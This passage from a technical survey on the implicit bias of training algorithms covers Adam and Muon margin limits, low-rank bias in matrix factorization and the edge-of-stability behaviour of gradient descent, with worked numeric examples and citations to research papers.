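Without its two running averages, Adam moves each weight by η·g/(|g| + ε), where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. If |g| is much larger than ε, the weight moves by about η, as in sign descent. If |g| is much smaller than ε, the weight moves by about (η/ε)·g, as in gradient descent with a much larger learning rate.

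On the two-point dataset, the point (2, 1) eventually dominates the gradient, and the two slopes then have sizes of about 2L and L, where L is the loss. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the first weight moves 1.005 times as far as the second when L is 10⁻⁶, 1.33 times as far when L is 10⁻⁸, and 1.98 times as far when L is 10⁻¹⁰. The steps therefore turn from (1, 1) toward (2, 1) as the loss falls past 10⁻⁸, which happens after about 6,000 steps with η = 0.001.

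But by then the weights are large and point along (1, 1), and they then grow only like log t. The predicted label of (1, −1.5) becomes positive only after nearly 10¹⁶ steps, when the loss is about 3 × 10⁻²². Both theorems are correct, but in this example the ℓ∞ limit describes any feasible training run.

Experiments are consistent with these results. Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 50 random examples for a million steps, and Adam approached the maximum ℓ∞ margin with both ε = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁸. In experiments with several classes, Fan and colleagues found that the classifier moved first toward the margin that sign descent maximizes and later toward the one that gradient descent maximizes.

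The placement of ε affects when the switch occurs. Wang and colleagues put ε inside the square root, so the switch comes when slopes are about √ε, which is 10⁻⁴ for ε = 10⁻⁸, rather than at 10⁻⁸. They also argued that ε improves generalization by leading Adam to a large Euclidean margin. That argument applies only when training runs long enough to reach the second phase and a large Euclidean margin helps on the data.

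AdamW adds weight decay to Adam, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and can keep the weights from growing forever. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xie and Li proved in 2024 that if AdamW with negligible ε converges, it converges to a KKT point of minimizing the loss under a limit on the largest weight.

### AdaGrad and its history

AdaGrad, an older adaptive optimizer, divides each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of the sum of all its past squares. Adam uses a running average instead, so the influence of old gradients fades. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers with the exponential loss, AdaGrad's sums stay finite under conditions on the starting point and step size. Early gradients therefore have a lasting effect on the updates, and the limiting direction can depend on the starting point and step size.

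Wang and colleagues showed that on homogeneous networks, AdaGrad tends toward KKT points of the problem of minimizing Σ aᵢwᵢ² while giving every example a score of at least 1, where aᵢ is the final value of the root for parameter i (with ε included). On the two-point dataset, equal roots lead to (2, 1), as in gradient descent. If the first root ends up twice as large as the second, AdaGrad goes to (1, 1), the limit of sign descent. When they trained a three-parameter network from 100 random starts, the roots differed from run to run. The corresponding denominators in RMSProp and Adam always became equal across parameters, because only ε remained in them.

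### Adam with one example at a time

Full-batch training is rare in practice, and small batches can remove Adam's ℓ∞ bias. *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam with ε = 0, processing one example per step in a fixed cycle. SGD maximizes the Euclidean margin at any batch size, as gradient descent does, but the margin Adam maximizes can change with batch size.

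Full-batch and per-sample Adam behave differently because full-batch Adam adds the examples' slopes before squaring, while per-sample Adam squares each slope separately. Suppose two examples have slopes of 3 and −2 for one weight, and 3 and 2 for another. Full-batch Adam adds the slopes to get 1 and 5, then divides each sum by its own size, so both weights move equally far. For per-sample Adam, the squared slopes sum to 13 for both weights. If β₂ is close to 1, it moves the weights over one pass by distances roughly proportional to 1/√13 and 5/√13. The second weight moves about five times as far, so the sizes of the gradients matter again.

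The two denominators are equal here because the slopes have the same sizes for both weights. Baek and colleagues built whole datasets with this property by giving all the entries within each example the same absolute value. One such dataset, with the labels already multiplied in, is (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4). Its largest Euclidean margin is in the direction (19, 13, 11, 5), whereas every ℓ∞ solution gives the first two weights the same size. They proved that per-sample Adam converges to the largest Euclidean margin on data of this kind, assuming that β₁ ≤ β₂, the loss goes to zero, and the learning rate decays like 1/tᵃ with 2/3 < a ≤ 1.

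For general data, they analyzed a simplified algorithm that matches per-sample Adam as β₂ approaches 1. If its weights and updates both converge in direction and the support vectors are linearly independent, the limit maximizes a margin in a weighted Euclidean norm. The norm's coefficients depend on how much each support vector contributes to the solution, and those contributions depend on the norm, so the two must be solved for together.

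This limit can match either familiar margin or neither. On random Gaussian data, per-sample Adam settled on a direction different from both, which agreed with the calculated solution. On another constructed dataset, it reached the ℓ∞ margin. The calculation for (2, 1) and (5, −1) also gives the ℓ∞ margin. Only (2, 1) is a support vector, so only its slopes enter the denominator, and dividing 2 by 2 and 1 by 1 gives (1, 1).

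Signum preserves the bias toward the largest ℓ∞ margin because it takes the sign of a running average of the gradient, combining the examples' gradients before discarding their sizes. Baek and colleagues proved that it gets as close as desired to that margin at any batch size if its momentum β is close enough to 1. The proof requires β to be extremely close to 1. With 1,000 batches per pass, 1 − β below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ is sufficient. In their experiment with ten examples, β = 0.99 was enough even at batch size one.

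### When Muon loses its spectral bias

Muon has a constant like Adam's ε, and it raises the same problem. In practice, Muon divides its input by the Frobenius norm plus ε, with a default ε of 10⁻⁷. Each of its five Newton–Schulz rounds then applies the polynomial

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

to the singular values. The results usually land somewhere near 1, but very small singular values don't get that far. For these, each round multiplies the value by about 3.4445, so five rounds multiply it by about 485.

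*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, October 2026) proved that this version of Muon tends toward the largest Frobenius margin, like gradient descent. Once the norm of the gradient G is much smaller than ε, dividing by the norm plus ε is almost the same as dividing by ε, so the update is about (485/ε)·G. The remaining differences from gradient descent add up to a finite total, so Muon's weights stay within a fixed distance of a gradient-descent path. Because the weights on that path grow without bound, both converge to the same direction.

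The theorem covers linear classifiers with two classes, separable data, full batches and a small constant learning rate. It holds for the logistic and exponential losses without momentum, and for the logistic loss with momentum. The learning rates it allows depend heavily on the loss. For diag(2, 1) without momentum, the logistic loss condition allows rates only up to about 1.65 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the default ε. The exponential loss condition doesn't involve ε and allows rates of about 5 × 10⁻⁴.

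As with Adam, the switch may come too late to matter, because the five rounds act as simple multiplication only when the gradient's norm is well below ε/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Setting ε to zero doesn't restore the spectral margin. The table gives the limits for the single example diag(2, 1) when the weights start at zero and the optimizer uses no momentum. The ratio is the first diagonal weight divided by the second.

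| Version of Muon | Ratio in the limit | Margin reached |
|---|---|---|
| Exact UVᵀ | 1 | Spectral |
| Five rounds, ε > 0 | 2 | Frobenius |
| Five rounds, ε = 0 | About 0.62 | Neither |

In this example, with ε = 0, the polynomial maps the larger singular value to about 0.69 and the smaller one to about 1.11. The weaker direction therefore gets the larger weight, so the resulting classifier labels the input diag(1, −0.8) negative, although exact spectral descent and gradient descent both lead to a positive label. Unlike the effect of ε, this distortion is present from the first step.

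More rounds can restore the spectral margin. Wu and colleagues proved this for the polynomial 1.5s − 0.5s³, which moves every singular value between 0 and 1 closer to 1 in each round. The result holds with a fixed positive ε and the exponential loss, if the learning rate decays like 1/t and the number of rounds grows like log t. At step one million, their schedule uses 69 rounds instead of five. For the standard polynomial, they proved recovery only with an ε designed to change with the gradient and include a random factor. Whether a fixed ε can also work is an open question.

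### Steepest descent on homogeneous networks

All these results for Muon, and most of those for sign descent, concern linear classifiers. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) proved that Lyu and Li's results for gradient flow on homogeneous networks also hold for steepest descent in any norm, if the steps are infinitely small. The smoothed margin in that norm never decreases once the summed exponential loss is below 1, and the limiting directions are KKT points of that norm's margin problem.

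The version published in 2025 proved the KKT result only for norms whose square is smooth, which excluded sign descent and coordinate descent. An updated proof removes this restriction and also covers norms that combine several layers, such as the largest spectral norm among the layers' weight matrices, which corresponds to spectral descent on every layer. Tsilivis and colleagues name margins after the dual norm, so what they call the "ℓ1 margin" is called the ℓ∞ margin here.

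As with gradient descent, a KKT point can fall far short of the largest possible margin. In the earlier example with the network u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, where u₁ and v₁ start at zero, sign descent also moves in the direction (0, 0, 1, 1). This direction has an ℓ∞ margin of 1, while (1, 1, 1, 1) has a margin of 3.

The theorem doesn't cover Adam, but it fits what Tsilivis and colleagues saw when they trained small networks on pairs of handwritten digits. Adam with its default ε first increased the ℓ∞ margin and shifted toward the Euclidean margin only once the loss fell below 10⁻⁷.

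However, a larger margin in the right norm doesn't guarantee better predictions. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a sparse network, a task that should favor coordinate descent. Runs that used coordinate descent from the start often generalized well. Switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent as soon as the network fit the data barely improved test accuracy. In that task, the optimizer's path before the exact fit mattered more than the increase in margin afterward.

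## The pull toward low rank in matrix factorization

Researchers have studied how training reaches an exact fit in most detail for matrix factorization, in which gradient descent adjusts several matrices until their product fits the data. When the matrices' entries start out small, the product often ends up with low or nearly low rank, although no term in the loss favors low rank.

### Rank and missing entries

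The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r rank-one matrices. In matrix completion, a model predicts the missing entries of a matrix, such as a table of film ratings, from the known ones. If the table had rank one, each rating would be a number for the viewer multiplied by a number for the film.

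In the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), any number in the last place gives an exact fit, but only 4 gives rank one, because (2, 4) is twice (1, 2). Finding the lowest-rank completion is NP-hard in general, as *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) notes, so no known method is fast on every problem. The usual substitute is to minimize the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which is a convex problem. However, the completion with the smallest nuclear norm may not have the lowest rank. In this example, the nuclear norm is smallest when the last entry is 1, which gives a rank-two matrix with singular values 3 and 1, for a sum of 4. The rank-one matrix has singular values 5 and 0, for a sum of 5.

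In a factorized model, the matrix is a product W = W_N···W₁ and training adjusts the factors, which makes the model a linear network with N layers. If the factors' inner dimensions are large enough, the product can be any matrix, so the factorization doesn't limit the rank, but it does change how training affects the missing entries. When gradient descent adjusts the entries of W directly, the gradient of the loss with respect to a missing entry is always zero, so that entry keeps its starting value. In a factorized model, the parameters that determine the observed entries usually also affect the missing ones.

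### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) studied products of the form UUᵀ, where U is a full-size square matrix. They conjectured that as the starting matrix shrinks to zero, the endpoint of gradient descent with infinitely small steps approaches the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, provided that the limit exists and fits the data.

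They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Each observation is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, and the weights form a measurement matrix A. With a single observation, the product of the factors at any time is exp(sA)·X₀·exp(sA), where X₀ is the starting matrix and s is a running total of the error. Starting from a smaller matrix requires a larger s to fit the data, which makes the top eigenvector of A more dominant in the product. In matrix completion, each observation is a single entry, and the measurement matrices usually don't commute, so the proof doesn't cover most of these problems.

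The rest of the evidence was experimental. From 300 random measurements, gradient descent on full-size factors closely recovered a 50 × 50 matrix of rank two. On a dataset of about 100,000 film ratings, it reached an exact fit with a nuclear norm of 8,876, close to the minimum of 8,391, while gradient descent on the matrix entries gave 20,912. Gunasekar and colleagues also searched a grid of 3 × 3 problems with four observations each. Starting points of size 0.001 or less usually led to nearly minimal nuclear norms, but a starting point of size 1 often didn't.

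Many of these problems couldn't show whether gradient descent favors low nuclear norm or low rank, because the same matrix minimizes both when there are enough observations. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 with fewer observed entries. Gradient descent then reached solutions with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, and they were closer to the true matrix. The effect was stronger at depth three than at depth two.

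Effective rank is a version of rank that gives little weight to small singular values. One definition divides the nuclear norm by the largest singular value. Under this definition, a matrix with two nonzero singular values has effective rank 2 if they are equal and close to 1 if one is much smaller than the other.

### How singular values grow

Arora and colleagues also derived how each singular value σ of the product changes under gradient flow:

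σ′ = N·σ^(2 − 2/N)·p.

Here p is the rate at which the loss would fall per unit increase in σ, with everything else held fixed. The law assumes balanced factors, meaning that neighboring layers start with matching singular values and directions. This is approximately true when the initial weights are small and random.

The exponent comes from the chain rule. Suppose σ is a product of N equal numbers, each σ^(1/N). The slope for any one of them is p times the product of the other N − 1, and that product equals σ^(1 − 1/N). Changing the number by a small amount changes σ by σ^(1 − 1/N) times that amount. Multiplying the two factors of σ^(1 − 1/N) and adding the N contributions gives N·σ^(2 − 2/N).

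At depth one the exponent is zero, so the size of a singular value doesn't affect how fast it grows. At depth two, a singular value of 1 grows 100 times as fast as one of 0.01 with the same p. At depth three it grows about 460 times as fast, and the ratio approaches 10,000 as depth increases. Greater depth therefore widens the gap between the components that start to grow early and the rest.

The depth-two case has an exact solution if the model sees every entry. For a component whose true strength is s, p equals s − σ, so

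σ′ = 2σ(s − σ).

Each component grows logistically. A component of strength s that starts at a small value α is half learned at about t = ln(s/α)/(2s). With α = 0.0001, this time is 1.3 for a component of strength 4 and 4.6 for one of strength 1.

| Time | Component of strength 4 | Component of strength 1 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 1.00 |
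| 2 | 3.98 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| 4.6 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 1.24 |

Between the two half-learned times, the model is close to a rank-one matrix. In *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021) calculated when such stages begin and end for ordinary gradient descent with finite steps. In their example, the target's nonzero eigenvalues were 10, 5 and 1. The effective rank fell to 1, then rose to plateaus at 1.5 and 1.6. These three values are the effective ranks of the target's best approximations of rank one, two and three. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that these stages persist when the target matrix is perturbed.

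When every entry is observed, only one matrix fits the data, and training ends there regardless of the order in which the components grow. The order affects the outcome when entries are missing, because training may reach a low-rank matrix that fits all the observed entries and stop before the remaining components have grown.

Other update rules can change the order. Muon tends to learn all the components at about the same time, and *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that Adam has no low-rank bias from the same small initialization.

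### Greedy low-rank learning

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, described the path with missing entries as an algorithm, which they called greedy low-rank learning. It begins with the zero matrix and repeats three steps:

1. Find the rank-one direction in which the loss falls fastest.
2. Add a tiny component in that direction, then run gradient descent on all the components so far until the gradient is zero.
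3. Stop if the loss is as low as it can be. Otherwise, return to step 1.

For depth two, they proved that gradient flow follows the first round of this algorithm as the initialization shrinks to zero, if one direction is strictly steeper than the others. If the resulting rank-one matrix fits the data, gradient flow ends there too. Their theorem about later rounds needs further assumptions about how the path approaches each stopping point, and they expect these to hold in typical cases. In experiments on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three with 30% of its entries observed, gradient descent followed the algorithm's path more closely as the initialization shrank.

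In the example with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), the rank-one matrix that grows from zero can stop only at an exact fit, so the missing entry becomes 4. Minimizing the nuclear norm would make it 1. Li and colleagues refuted the 2017 conjecture with a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix that contains this example as a block, with 2 replaced by a number R. For R = 100, gradient flow from a vanishingly small starting point ends at an exact fit with a nuclear norm of 20,002, although another exact fit has a nuclear norm of 400.

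Greedy learning depends on the path training takes, because the rank rises only after the best nearby solution with fewer components has failed to fit the data. A norm, by contrast, assigns a number to each exact fit regardless of how training reached it. Greedy learning doesn't always find the lowest possible rank. Finding it is NP-hard, so a simple greedy method can't be expected to succeed every time.

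The conjecture's prediction still holds in some settings. Zhao points out that low-rank recovery can be proved when the measurements approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix.

### A missing entry that grows without limit

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a problem on which no norm can describe the outcome. The model sees three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, and x is missing:

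```
W = | x  1 |
    | 1  0 |
```

The singular values of this matrix multiply to 1 and add up to √(x² + 4). They are both 1 at x = 0, and about 100.01 and 0.01 at x = 100. The nuclear norm, which is their sum, is therefore smallest at x = 0, where the effective rank is highest. As x grows, every norm goes to infinity, while the matrix approaches rank one without reaching it.

Whether x grows depends on the determinant of the product matrix, which is the top-left entry times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two. By the law of Arora and colleagues, a singular value slows down at least in proportion to its size as it shrinks, so it can't reach zero in finite time. The determinant therefore keeps its starting sign. Every exact fit has a determinant of −1, so training that starts with a positive determinant can lower the loss toward zero but never reach it.

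For the determinant to stay positive, the top-left entry, x, times the bottom-right entry must exceed the product of the two off-diagonal entries, which approaches 1. The bottom-right entry is shrinking toward zero, so the size of x must grow without limit. By the time the loss (half the sum of the squared errors) is 0.0001, the size of x is at least about 70.

A random start, however small, has a positive determinant with probability one half under common distributions. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss goes to zero at depth two if the product of the factors starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, and they saw the same in experiments at other depths.

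This example doesn't strictly contradict the 2017 conjecture, which applies only if training converges to a finite matrix. But the conflict also arises when x stays finite. If the 0 is replaced by 0.001 and the determinant again starts positive, an exact fit needs an x of at least 1,000, while the nuclear norm is still smallest near x = 0. For any norm, a small enough entry there makes the ratio of the final norm to the minimum arbitrarily large.

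The result shows that gradient descent's bias in matrix factorization can't be summarized as a penalty on any norm of the product. Arora and colleagues cite a related finding that, for networks with three or more layers, adding a penalty term to the loss on W can't exactly reproduce the path of the product.

### Observations that share no parameters

Rank minimization doesn't describe every case either. Suppose the matrix has rows (1, ?) and (?, 1). Filling both gaps with 1 gives a rank-one matrix, but training a depth-two factorization W₂W₁ usually ends at rank two. Each entry of the product is a row of W₂ times a column of W₁, so the two observed entries depend on separate parameters and train independently. From a small random start, each row and its column align along their own random direction. Both missing entries end near the cosine of the angle between these two directions, and that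 cosine is 1 only if the directions coincide. The greedy theorem doesn't apply because the loss is equally steep in two directions at zero.

With three or more factors, both observed entries depend on the middle factors, which couples their training. In *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, Shin and Yun (2026) studied observations arranged in blocks along the diagonal. They proved that, for a family of starting points, training converges to rank one if and only if it is coupled. Training is coupled in networks of depth three or more unless their factors start out diagonal.

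Early training can have a lasting effect. Shin and Yun found that depth-two networks trained first on a few uncoupled entries failed to reach low rank even after more entries were added. Those added entries would have coupled the networks' training if they had been present from the start. Deeper networks avoided this failure.

### Diagonal linear networks

In a diagonal linear network, every weight matrix is diagonal, so the model is a linear predictor in which each weight is a product of parameters that no other weight shares. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) uses the form

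wᵢ = uᵢᴺ − vᵢᴺ,

where N is the depth and the subtraction allows negative weights. The squared model with w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂² is a simple version of this.

When the matrices are diagonal, the weights take the place of singular values. The number of nonzero weights corresponds to rank, and the ℓ1 norm corresponds to the nuclear norm, so a low-rank matrix corresponds to a sparse vector, one with few nonzero entries. Diagonal matrices always commute, so the 2017 proof applies and a single norm describes the bias in this case. In the limit as the initialization goes to zero, gradient flow finds the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, as in the squared model.

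Woodworth, Golan and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed that the size of the initial parameters controls how strong this bias is. In what they called the rich regime, the parameters start small and have to grow many times over, and the ones that grow fastest dominate. In the kernel regime, the parameters start large and change little relative to their size, so the model behaves like ordinary linear regression and approaches the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm.

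The equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 shows the transition. In the table, the start is the initial value shared by uᴺ and vᴺ, so both weights begin at zero. The steps are infinitely small.

| Start | Final weights at depth 2 | Final weights at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | (0.86, 2.07) |
| 0.01 | (0.155, 2.42) | (0.048, 2.48) |
| 0.0001 | (0.016, 2.49) | (0.0007, 2.50) |

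The top row matches plain gradient descent, and the bottom row is close to the sparse solution (0, 2.5).

### How small the start has to be

The low-rank and sparse results hold in the limit as the starting size shrinks to zero, and at depth two the approach to that limit can be very slow. Suppose the slope for one component is 90% as steep as for another throughout training, and training ends when the steeper one reaches 1. At depth two, the weaker component ends at the starting size raised to the power 0.1, so a starting size of 10⁻¹⁰ still leaves it at 0.1. At depth three, it ends at no more than 1,000 times its starting size, which is about 10⁻⁷ for the same start.

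*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* describes the same difference for diagonal networks, where those of depth two need an exponentially small starting scale to reach the sparse regime and deeper ones need only a polynomially small one. Arora and colleagues saw it in matrix completion, where reducing the starting scale below 0.001 still changed the results at depth two but had no visible effect at depths three and four. Li and colleagues proved a similar advantage for deeper factorizations in the first round of greedy learning, though they found little further gain beyond depth three.

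In matrix problems, a large initialization can leave extra components in the solution. In one matrix completion problem in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models* (Bai, 2024), a small initialization led to a rank-three solution and a large one to a rank-four solution. *Limitations of Implicit Bias in Matrix Sensing* (2020) concludes that there is in general no bias toward the low-rank matrix that generated the data unless the initialization is near zero. It also found that the rank of the starting matrix matters.

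*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) reports that the relative sizes of a diagonal network's initial parameters matter as well as their overall size. If the parameters that multiply together start with very different sizes, the network moves toward the kernel regime even when the initialization is small overall.

### Weights that keep growing

Much of the theory assumes that the weights stay bounded, which they don't in the Razin and Cohen example. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, compare such cases to the power method, which finds the top eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by that matrix. The vector may grow without limit, but its direction converges because its component along the top eigenvector grows fastest.

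They then separated direction from size by writing the product as UDUᵀ, where U has a limited norm and D is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries. They tested this on a 100 × 100 matrix of rank three with 900 sampled entries. After a million steps, the ordinary factorization was only approximately low rank, and how quickly its singular values fell off depended on the size of the initialization. The UDUᵀ factorization reached rank three with every initialization and step size they tried.

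Hou and colleagues also proved that the two forms have the same fixed points, the matrices at which training can stop, so the difference in rank must come from the path that training takes.

### Networks with nonlinear layers

The equations for singular values assume a linear network, but some nonlinear networks also learn in stages. They pass near a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. For two-layer linear networks, *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that the model at each saddle consists of the strongest components so far, and that the time training spends near the saddle grows like the logarithm of one over the initialization size.

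*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks also move from saddle to saddle if the training inputs are orthogonal. The proof assumes that no two hidden units are active on the same set of relevant examples. The paper predicts that units sharing a set would line up and act as a single unit, so each group would form a rank-one subnetwork.

*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) shows that in two-layer networks with smooth nonlinear units, each gradient-descent step changes the first layer's weights mostly within a low-dimensional subspace. Low-rank updates don't guarantee low-rank weights, however, because the weights also include their random full-rank initial values, which are negligible only if they are small.

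Low rank can also conflict with a large margin. A 2026 paper also called *The Implicit Bias of Depth* found that training a simplified model of a deep classifier often ended at a low-rank solution even though another solution had a clearly larger margin. The final effective rank fell with depth and rose with the size of the initial weights, as in matrix factorization.

These results cover simplified models, particular data or particular layers. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) listed proofs of saddle-to-saddle learning only for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data, and described the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

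## The learning rate as a limit on sharpness

Most of the results so far describe training with very small steps. Practical learning rates are larger, which adds another bias. As in the one-equation example, gradient descent can't settle at an exact fit whose sharpness is above 2/η. Raising the learning rate η lowers this limit, so gradient descent can settle at fewer of the exact fits.

### Where the threshold comes from

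Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like a parabola, ½Sx², where S is the curvature and x is the distance from the bottom. The slope is Sx, so one step of gradient descent replaces x with

x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

If S is below 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, and x shrinks toward zero. If S is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step.

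With several parameters, the loss along each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate parabola, and the steepest parabola determines whether training is stable. Suppose the curvatures along two eigenvectors are 10 and 1. A learning rate of 0.19 multiplies the distances from the minimum in these directions by −0.9 and 0.81 at each step, so both shrink. A learning rate of 0.21 multiplies them by −1.1 and 0.79, and after 50 steps the distance in the steep direction has grown more than a hundredfold.

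### Exact fits that a learning rate rules out

Take the earlier model that multiplies its input by a product of two parameters, now written x and y, with the loss

L = ½(xy − 1)².

At an exact fit, where xy = 1, the Hessian has rows (y², 1) and (1, x²). Its determinant, x²y² − 1, is zero, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other is the sum of the diagonal entries, x² + y². With η = 0.8, the limit on this sum is 2/0.8 = 2.5.

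| Exact fit (x, y) | Sharpness | Factor per step at η = 0.8 | Can training settle there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.00 | −0.60 | Yes |
| (1.25, 0.8) | 2.20 | −0.76 | Yes |
| (1.6, 0.625) | 2.95 | −1.36 | No |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | −2.40 | No |
| (3, 1/3) | 9.11 | −6.29 | No |

Among the fits with positive parameters, only those with x between about 0.71 and 1.41 are flat enough. Gradient descent could stay at (3, 1/3) if it landed there exactly, since the gradient there is zero, but even the smallest error would grow.

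The threshold rules out some solutions but doesn't determine which of the others training reaches. Whether low sharpness changes a network's predictions is a separate question.

### Sharpness rises to the limit and stays there

Standard convergence proofs assume that sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) gave the first broad evidence that this assumption fails at practical learning rates. Researchers had already observed parts of the pattern, such as a final sharpness close to 2/η.

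In one experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The learning rate was 0.01, so the limit on sharpness was 2/0.01 = 200. The sharpness rose during training until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and the oscillation grew, as it would on a parabola. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked.

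The weights would have diverged on a parabola, but the network's loss kept falling over the long run, with many brief rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues called the initial rise in sharpness "progressive sharpening" and the regime that follows it the "edge of stability".

The same pattern appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, each trained with both squared loss and cross-entropy at a range of learning rates. It also appeared in a Transformer trained on text, in deep linear networks trained on random data, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10.

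Keeping the sharpness below the limit throughout training is possible but very slow. When Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow on a VGG image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To follow that path, gradient descent would need a learning rate below about 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, it reached the same training accuracy in 329 steps. The limit at that rate is 12.5, so the two runs end at very different sharpness.

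In many of the networks, runs at different learning rates followed nearly the same path until each reached the sharpness limit set by its learning rate and left the shared path. The Transformer and the deep linear networks were exceptions.

To test whether the learning rate was limiting the sharpness, Cohen and colleagues trained a network at the edge of stability with η = 2/200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped near the new limit. A network trained with a decaying learning rate may therefore end up much sharper than its early learning rate would have allowed.

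With cross-entropy, the second derivative of the loss shrinks as the margins grow late in training, so the sharpness typically falls and the 2/η limit may stop mattering. Under SGD, the sharpness doesn't settle at 2/η either, because batch noise tends to lower it further.

### Catapults early in training

Sharpness can also be above the limit when training starts. According to Cohen and colleagues, Lewkowycz and colleagues found in 2020 that gradient descent doesn't always diverge in this case. After some initial instability, it sometimes jumps to a region flat enough for its learning rate, which is called the catapult effect. At the edge of stability, by contrast, sharpness starts below the limit, rises to it and then stays near it.

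Both outcomes occur with the loss ½(xy − 1)². With η = 0.8, a run from (2, 0.51) starts near the fit (2, 0.5) with a loss of only 0.0002, but that fit is too sharp for this learning rate. The error r = xy − 1 changes sign and more than doubles at each of the first five steps, and the loss reaches about 0.95. The run then passes close to (0, 0) and settles near (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2. A run from (3, 0.34) starts near a much sharper fit, and its loss goes to infinity.

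The first run reached a flatter fit because its steps shrank the difference x² − y². Each step multiplies this difference by 1 − η²r². With infinitely small steps, the difference never changes, so the starting point alone determines which positive fit training reaches. Finite steps shrink the difference when the error is of moderate size, which brings x and y closer in size. At an exact fit, the sharpness is √((x² − y²)² + 4), so a smaller difference means a flatter fit.

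### Why oscillation lowers the sharpness

On a parabola, the curvature is the same everywhere, so nothing stops an unstable oscillation. In a network, the curvature varies, and the oscillation pushes the weights toward regions of lower curvature. Damian, Nichani and Lee named this effect self-stabilization in 2023. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation.

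Suppose the weights oscillate around a center w along the top eigenvector u, and that they are currently at w + au, where a is the size of the oscillation. Using the third derivatives of the loss, the gradient at that point is approximately

∇L(w + au) ≈ ∇L(w) + aSu + ½a²∇S.

The first term is the gradient at the center. The second causes the weights to bounce across the valley and changes sign with each bounce. The third comes from the change in curvature along u and equals ½a² times the gradient of uᵀHu, which is the sharpness S. This term never cancels, because a² is positive on both sides of the valley. Every gradient step therefore includes a step of size ½ηa² that lowers the sharpness, although S does not appear in the loss.

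The effect is exact in a made-up loss with three parameters, a, s and z:

L = ½sa² − ½s − ½z.

When a = 0, the sharpness is s, as long as s is positive. Raising either s or z lowers the loss, so gradient descent has a reason to increase the sharpness. Its updates are

- a ← (1 − ηs)a
- s ← s + ½η(1 − a²)
- z ← z + ½η

With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the limit on the sharpness s is 20. While the oscillation a is small, s rises. Once s passes 20, a starts to grow, and when the size of a exceeds 1, s falls. When s drops below 20, the oscillation shrinks and s can rise again.

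In networks, the measured sharpness has a sawtooth pattern because the push that lowers it is proportional to a², the square of the oscillation's amplitude. The oscillation barely affects sharpness until it grows large, and then it lowers sharpness quickly.

### The central flow

Following every bounce is difficult, especially when several Hessian eigenvalues reach the limit and the motion becomes chaotic. Cohen and colleagues instead described the average path. Averaging removes the second term of the gradient, since the average of a is zero, but it leaves the third. If σ² is the average of a², which is the variance of the oscillation, the average path follows

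dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

To find σ², they used the observation that sharpness stays at 2/η. By the chain rule, the sharpness along this path changes at the rate

dS/dt = −η∇S·∇L − ½ησ²‖∇S‖².

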